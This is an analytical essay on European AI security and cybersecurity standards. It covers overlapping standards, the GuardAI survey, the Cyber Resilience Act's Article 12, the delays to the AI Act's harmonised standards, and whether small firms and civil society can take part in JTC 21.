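Before an outside body can test a vehicle's detector, someone has to choose the standard. The maker of a driverless factory truck could easily have five to consider: EN 304 223 because a customer requires it, prEN 18282 once it is finished, a standard for the Cyber Resilience Act, ISO/IEC 27001 for the company's servers, and the safety standard for driverless industrial trucks. Several of these require a risk assessment and test records, but in different forms.

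### Reasons for having several

A standard that fits one law may not fit another, even on the same subject. The European Commission found that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, did not suit the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, because its concept of risk and its overall objective differed from the Act's. JTC 21 therefore had to write a separate standard, EN 18286. A company that sells worldwide may now need both, because following ISO/IEC 42001 alone would not give it a presumption of conformity with the Act.

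Buyers also have different needs. A shop that wants a chatbot can reasonably require its supplier to follow ETSI's 16-page baseline, but the shop would gain little from a 55-page method for high-risk systems.

The most convincing reason for having several standards is speed. The British government published its Code in January 2025, and ETSI had turned it into a European Standard by December. Companies can use that standard while JTC 21 is still working on prEN 18282. If Europe had planned a single standard for every AI system, a dispute about acceptance criteria for high-risk systems could have delayed basic rules on inventories and access rights for everyone.

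### What overlap costs

In the TIGARS notes of 2020, Bloomfield and colleagues recommended reducing duplicated standards work "to the minimum" because duplication can lead to inconsistency. One of their examples was risk management. ISO had a committee for it, but its software engineering committee had also published a standard on it and its AI committee was planning another.

The planned AI standard in this example appeared in 2023 as ISO/IEC 23894, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it as a European Standard in 2024. JTC 21 is now writing another standard on the same subject, prEN 18228, because the AI Act requires a process focused on harm to people.

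Documents with similar aims can still cause confusion if they define terms differently. The TIGARS notes point out that the University of York's assurance programme defined assurance as justified confidence, whereas the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 defines it as the grounds for confidence. A supplier that promises a hospital "assurance" could therefore mean an assessor's conclusion or a file of evidence. ETSI counts data poisoning as an adversarial attack, while CEN and CENELEC treat it separately. If a supplier reports that its detector passed "all adversarial tests", the buyer needs to know which definition the supplier used before concluding that the tests covered poisoning.

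Comparing five documents with one another takes ten comparisons, and four of them need repeating whenever one document changes. A company can reduce this work by keeping a single list of its own security measures and matching each document to it, which takes five comparisons and only one after a change. The burden is heaviest for small firms, because a large manufacturer can employ somebody to maintain the list, while a firm of ten people will probably pay a consultant or follow only the document its biggest customer requires.

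Bloomfield and colleagues also wanted an authoritative introduction to the field for newcomers, many of them IT companies without experience of safety engineering. JTC 21 is preparing a similar report for the AI Act. According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, it will explain how the harmonised standards relate to one another and to the law, but will contain no requirements or guidance. The report will not remove the overlap between standards, but it should be useful because, according to a post on the AI Standards Hub, getting a clear picture used to require access to committee meetings or piecing together minutes and draft work programmes.

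### What a count of 886 standards shows

The GuardAI project tried to find every standard relevant to secure AI in safety-critical uses. Mavroyiannos and colleagues listed everything from five committees (JTC 21, two ETSI committees, and the ISO/IEC committees for AI and for information security), then narrowed the list by hand.

| Stage | Published | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Everything from the five committees | 734 | 152 |
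| After initial filtering | 179 | 77 |
| After checking titles | 152 | 37 |
| After checking scopes | 28 | 19 |
| Chosen for detailed work | 2 | 4 |

Only 47 of the 886 documents, about 5%, passed the scope check. This is good evidence that finding the right standards takes considerable effort. GuardAI had staff from a national standards body to do this work, but a small vehicle maker would not have them.

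The count does not show that 886 standards overlap. The information security committee alone covers many subjects that have little to do with AI, such as encryption algorithms. Even the final 28 include a vocabulary for big data and a standard on homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with data without decrypting it. Neither duplicates anything in EN 304 223.

The selection also leaves out documents that a vehicle maker would need. None of the five committees specialises in vehicles, so ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO 26262 were not among the 886. Neither EN 304 223 nor the specification that preceded it is among the final 28, although seven other documents from the same ETSI committee are, including one on deepfakes. Another team using the same method could easily have chosen a different set.

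A column in the February 2026 GuardAI list marks eight of the published standards as harmonised, which could mislead a company. The Commission had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act at that time, so following those eight did not create a presumption of conformity.

A better measure of overlap would be how often a company has to prepare the same evidence in a different form. GuardAI's practice suggests that a team may use only a few standards closely. It based its evaluation criteria on two standards for neural network robustness and applied one on data quality to its drone images. The many other standards mainly take time because a team has to rule them out.

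Some additional documents may reduce the work. One of the four drafts GuardAI selected, the planned ETSI report TR 104 197 on AI functional safety and security, is meant to address how developers can give assurance that a design is both safe and secure. If it shows which test results can serve both purposes, it could save a vehicle maker more time than it takes to read.

### When the Cyber Resilience Act counts for the AI Act

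The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, and takes full effect in December 2027. Some products fall under both this law and the AI Act. For example, an AI system that controls traffic lights can be high-risk under the AI Act because it is a safety component in road traffic management, and the Cyber Resilience Act also covers it as a product with digital elements.

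Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer can satisfy the cybersecurity requirements of that law and the AI Act together if three conditions are met. The product must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements, and the manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities must meet the requirements that the same law sets for them. The EU declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer takes responsibility for compliance, must also demonstrate the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act.

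Because of the last condition, manufacturers cannot easily use Article 12 to avoid the AI Act. Encrypted connections and prompt updates would help protect the traffic system from intruders, but they would not show that its camera can still count cars when someone displays a misleading pattern. The manufacturer would also need evidence about attacks on the AI, and following prEN 18282, once it is finished, would be an obvious way to produce it.

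The rule covers cybersecurity but not the AI Act's requirements for accuracy and robustness. A company that meets Article 15 of the AI Act still has to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act. If the Cyber Resilience Act requires a stricter assessment for an important or critical product, the manufacturer cannot rely on self-assessment under the AI Act instead.

In August 2026, ETSI put 17 standards for the Cyber Resilience Act forward for approval. Poireault lists their subjects:

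- operating systems, boot managers, virtualisation containers and browsers
- routers, network interfaces, network management systems and virtual private networks
- firewalls, antivirus software, password managers, security monitoring systems and public key infrastructure, which manages digital certificates
- smart home appliances, home security systems, connected toys and wearables

None of the 17 standards is specifically about AI, although some of the products they cover may contain it, such as a toy that holds conversations. None is about vehicles either, and the Act excludes approved cars, buses and lorries. The Act does cover networked factory trucks, and the maker of one could benefit indirectly by buying an operating system that conforms to one of the standards. That would support a claim about the truck's software updates, but not a claim that its detector recognises a pedestrian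 in a patterned coat.

Several of the drafts require secure default settings, modern cryptography and a machine-readable list of software components. ETSI sent them to 41 organisations for comment and expected final versions by December 2026, a year before manufacturers need them.

### ETSI's gap analysis

ETSI's technical report TR 104 065, *AI Act mapping and gap analysis to ETSI workplan* (ETSI, 2025), compares ETSI's work with the AI Act article by article. It also matches each of the 13 principles in ETSI's baseline to the articles that principle may help with. Seven principles, including those on secure design, supply chains and testing, correspond at least partly to Article 15. ETSI describes its provisions on secure design as much more detailed than the Act.

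A developer that has already documented the source of its training data for ETSI's baseline can look up which articles of the Act that documentation may support. But ETSI warns that following a listed document does not guarantee that the developer meets the intent of the corresponding article.

The analysis is less useful for finding gaps. On Article 15, ETSI notes that metrics for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are "gaining interest" and points to an initial requirement in its specification on transparency, but does not specify how much resistance to attack is enough. ETSI also suggests that the Act's article on human oversight might keep some autonomous systems off the market. It considers whether functional safety methods could allow reasonable oversight without a person directly involved in each decision, but leaves this for further study.

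According to the report, ETSI's AI security committee had not started any work specifically to answer the Commission's request for standards. However, experts from ETSI and JTC 21 may attend each other's related meetings, and JTC 21 may cite ETSI's documents. Citing them more often would be a simple way to avoid writing the same definitions twice.

### Why the request went to CEN and CENELEC

Frost (2022) reported in *Standardization request in support of safe & trustworthy artificial intelligence* that the Commission had sent a first draft of its request to all three European standardisation bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, and that all three considered the work within their competence. By December, the European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) was addressed only to CEN and CENELEC. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, expressed serious concern about ETSI's exclusion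 in its position paper *Standardisation Request AI*.

The European Commission's final request, *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), requires CEN and CENELEC to report how they have taken ETSI's work into account "as appropriate". Its recitals do not explain why the request is not also addressed to ETSI.

A dispute about voting most likely explains the change. ActuIA connected it to the Commission's February 2022 standardisation strategy. There, the Commission criticised the voting power of certain multinational companies, particularly in ETSI, where companies are direct members. EU lawmakers then changed the rules so that national standards bodies take the main decisions on standards the Commission requests. CEN and CENELEC already worked that way and had a committee for AI.

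ETSI has since changed its voting rules for work requested by the EU, and it is now writing standards for the Cyber Resilience Act. The old objection therefore no longer seems to keep it from writing standards for cybersecurity legislation. But reassigning the AI work now would probably cause more delay than it prevented.

### How late the AI Act standards are

The table shows the successive deadlines for the AI Act standards.

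| When set | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022, in the draft request | 31 January 2025 | The final request set a later date |
| May 2023, in the first request | April 2025 | Missed |
| June 2025, in the replacement request | 31 August 2025 | Missed |
| October 2025, by CEN and CENELEC | Last quarter of 2026 | One standard available by October |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed both official deadlines and that every standard except the one on quality management was still under development. The work as a whole is therefore more than a year and a half behind the earliest date, which was set in the first request and is recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Drafted European Commission standardisation request regarding Artificial Intelligence*.

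The Commission's new request, issued in June 2025, set an unrealistic deadline. It gave CEN and CENELEC less than ten weeks, although they had reported significant delays in September 2024 and had told Euronews in April 2025 that the standards would not be ready until 2026 (Euronews, 2025).

The original timetable was also ambitious. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), but the first request allowed just under two. The quality management standard became applicable less than three and a half years after that request, later than the Commission had planned but sooner than average.

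Smith, a commentator on AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject, the standards bodies' limited resources, the need for consensus in an unusually large committee, and requirements in the Act that no existing international standard covered. The committee, JTC 21, has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries. Its size allows it to represent many interests, but it needs time to agree on a definition and even more to agree on a test for resistance to attack.

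In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the work. The group was to finish the six most delayed drafts and then send them to the regular working groups for information and final comments. This procedure and the option of skipping the formal vote save time mainly by giving people fewer chances to object before publication. That is reasonable for a document on vocabulary but riskier for one that defines adequate protection against an attack, because a weak definition could remain in force until the next edition.

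The request itself expires on 28 February 2027. Unless the Commission extends or replaces it, further delays could leave unfinished drafts without a valid request.

### What the Commission can do if the standards fail

Guidance is one of the European Commission's two main alternatives to harmonised standards. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it could issue guidance to fill gaps caused by the delay. This would help a provider understand what the law requires, but would not create a presumption of conformity.

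Article 41 of the AI Act also lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which are technical requirements set out in a legal act. It may do so if, for example, the standards bodies miss their deadline and no suitable standard is expected within a reasonable time. Like harmonised standards, common specifications create a presumption of conformity, but they put more pressure on companies because a provider that does not follow them has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

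The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications but would reconsider if finished standards proved inadequate. This caution is understandable, because the Commission would have to settle the same technical questions that have delayed JTC 21, such as how to test for poisoning, and would need many of the same experts. Correcting a weak clause in prEN 18282 would probably be faster than starting a rival text.

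On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed wider changes to the rules on standards. According to The Brussels Times, it wants to cut the average time a standard takes from six years to four, set clearer deadlines and clarify when it can use common specifications. The proposal would also let companies use interim results to support claims of conformity and allow other standards organisations to contribute.

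Using interim results could be particularly helpful for AI security, because a provider might be able to rely on an agreed list of attacks while the committee was still debating pass marks. But the Parliament and the Council must first approve the proposal, and the AI Act's high-risk requirements begin to apply in December 2027, so the change may come too late for the first companies that need it.

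### Who has time to take part

Delays affect who can influence a standard as well as when it appears. A large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years. Four organisations represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers in European standardisation. In its reply, the European Commission acknowledged that the length of the process and the cost of taking part are among their main difficulties.

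The EU pays for much of their work. Its average annual grants range from 366,000 euros for the trade union confederation ETUC to 1.65 million for Small Business Standards, and cover work on standards in every subject. Individual experts can also apply for support. The European Commission reports that the StandICT.eu fellowship programme has distributed over 7 million euros to more than 900 experts, or very roughly 8,000 euros each. This could pay for some travel and a few weeks of work, but not for several years on a committee.

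These organisations have some influence over the AI standards. Small Business Standards leads the JTC 21 working group on risk management and quality management, and consumer representatives sit in every working group. The environmental coalition mostly follows the work without joining the technical discussions.

The Commission cites a JTC 21 questionnaire to counter claims that industry dominates the group, but the questionnaire is weaker evidence of balance than it appears. The non-industry majority it reports includes "independents", who may be consultants with industry clients. A head count also does not show who writes the text or attends every meeting. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check how the group defined its categories.

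The Ombudswoman found no maladministration when she closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026, but she asked the Commission to push for more openness. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviews their standards meaningfully before approving them.

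Corporate Europe Observatory, which made the complaint, had asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that the ban on conflicts of interest in those rules would exclude companies that make AI systems, along with much of the necessary expertise. This is a good argument against a ban, but it does not apply to disclosure. JTC 21 could publish each expert's employer and require consultants to name their clients without excluding anyone or delaying the drafts.
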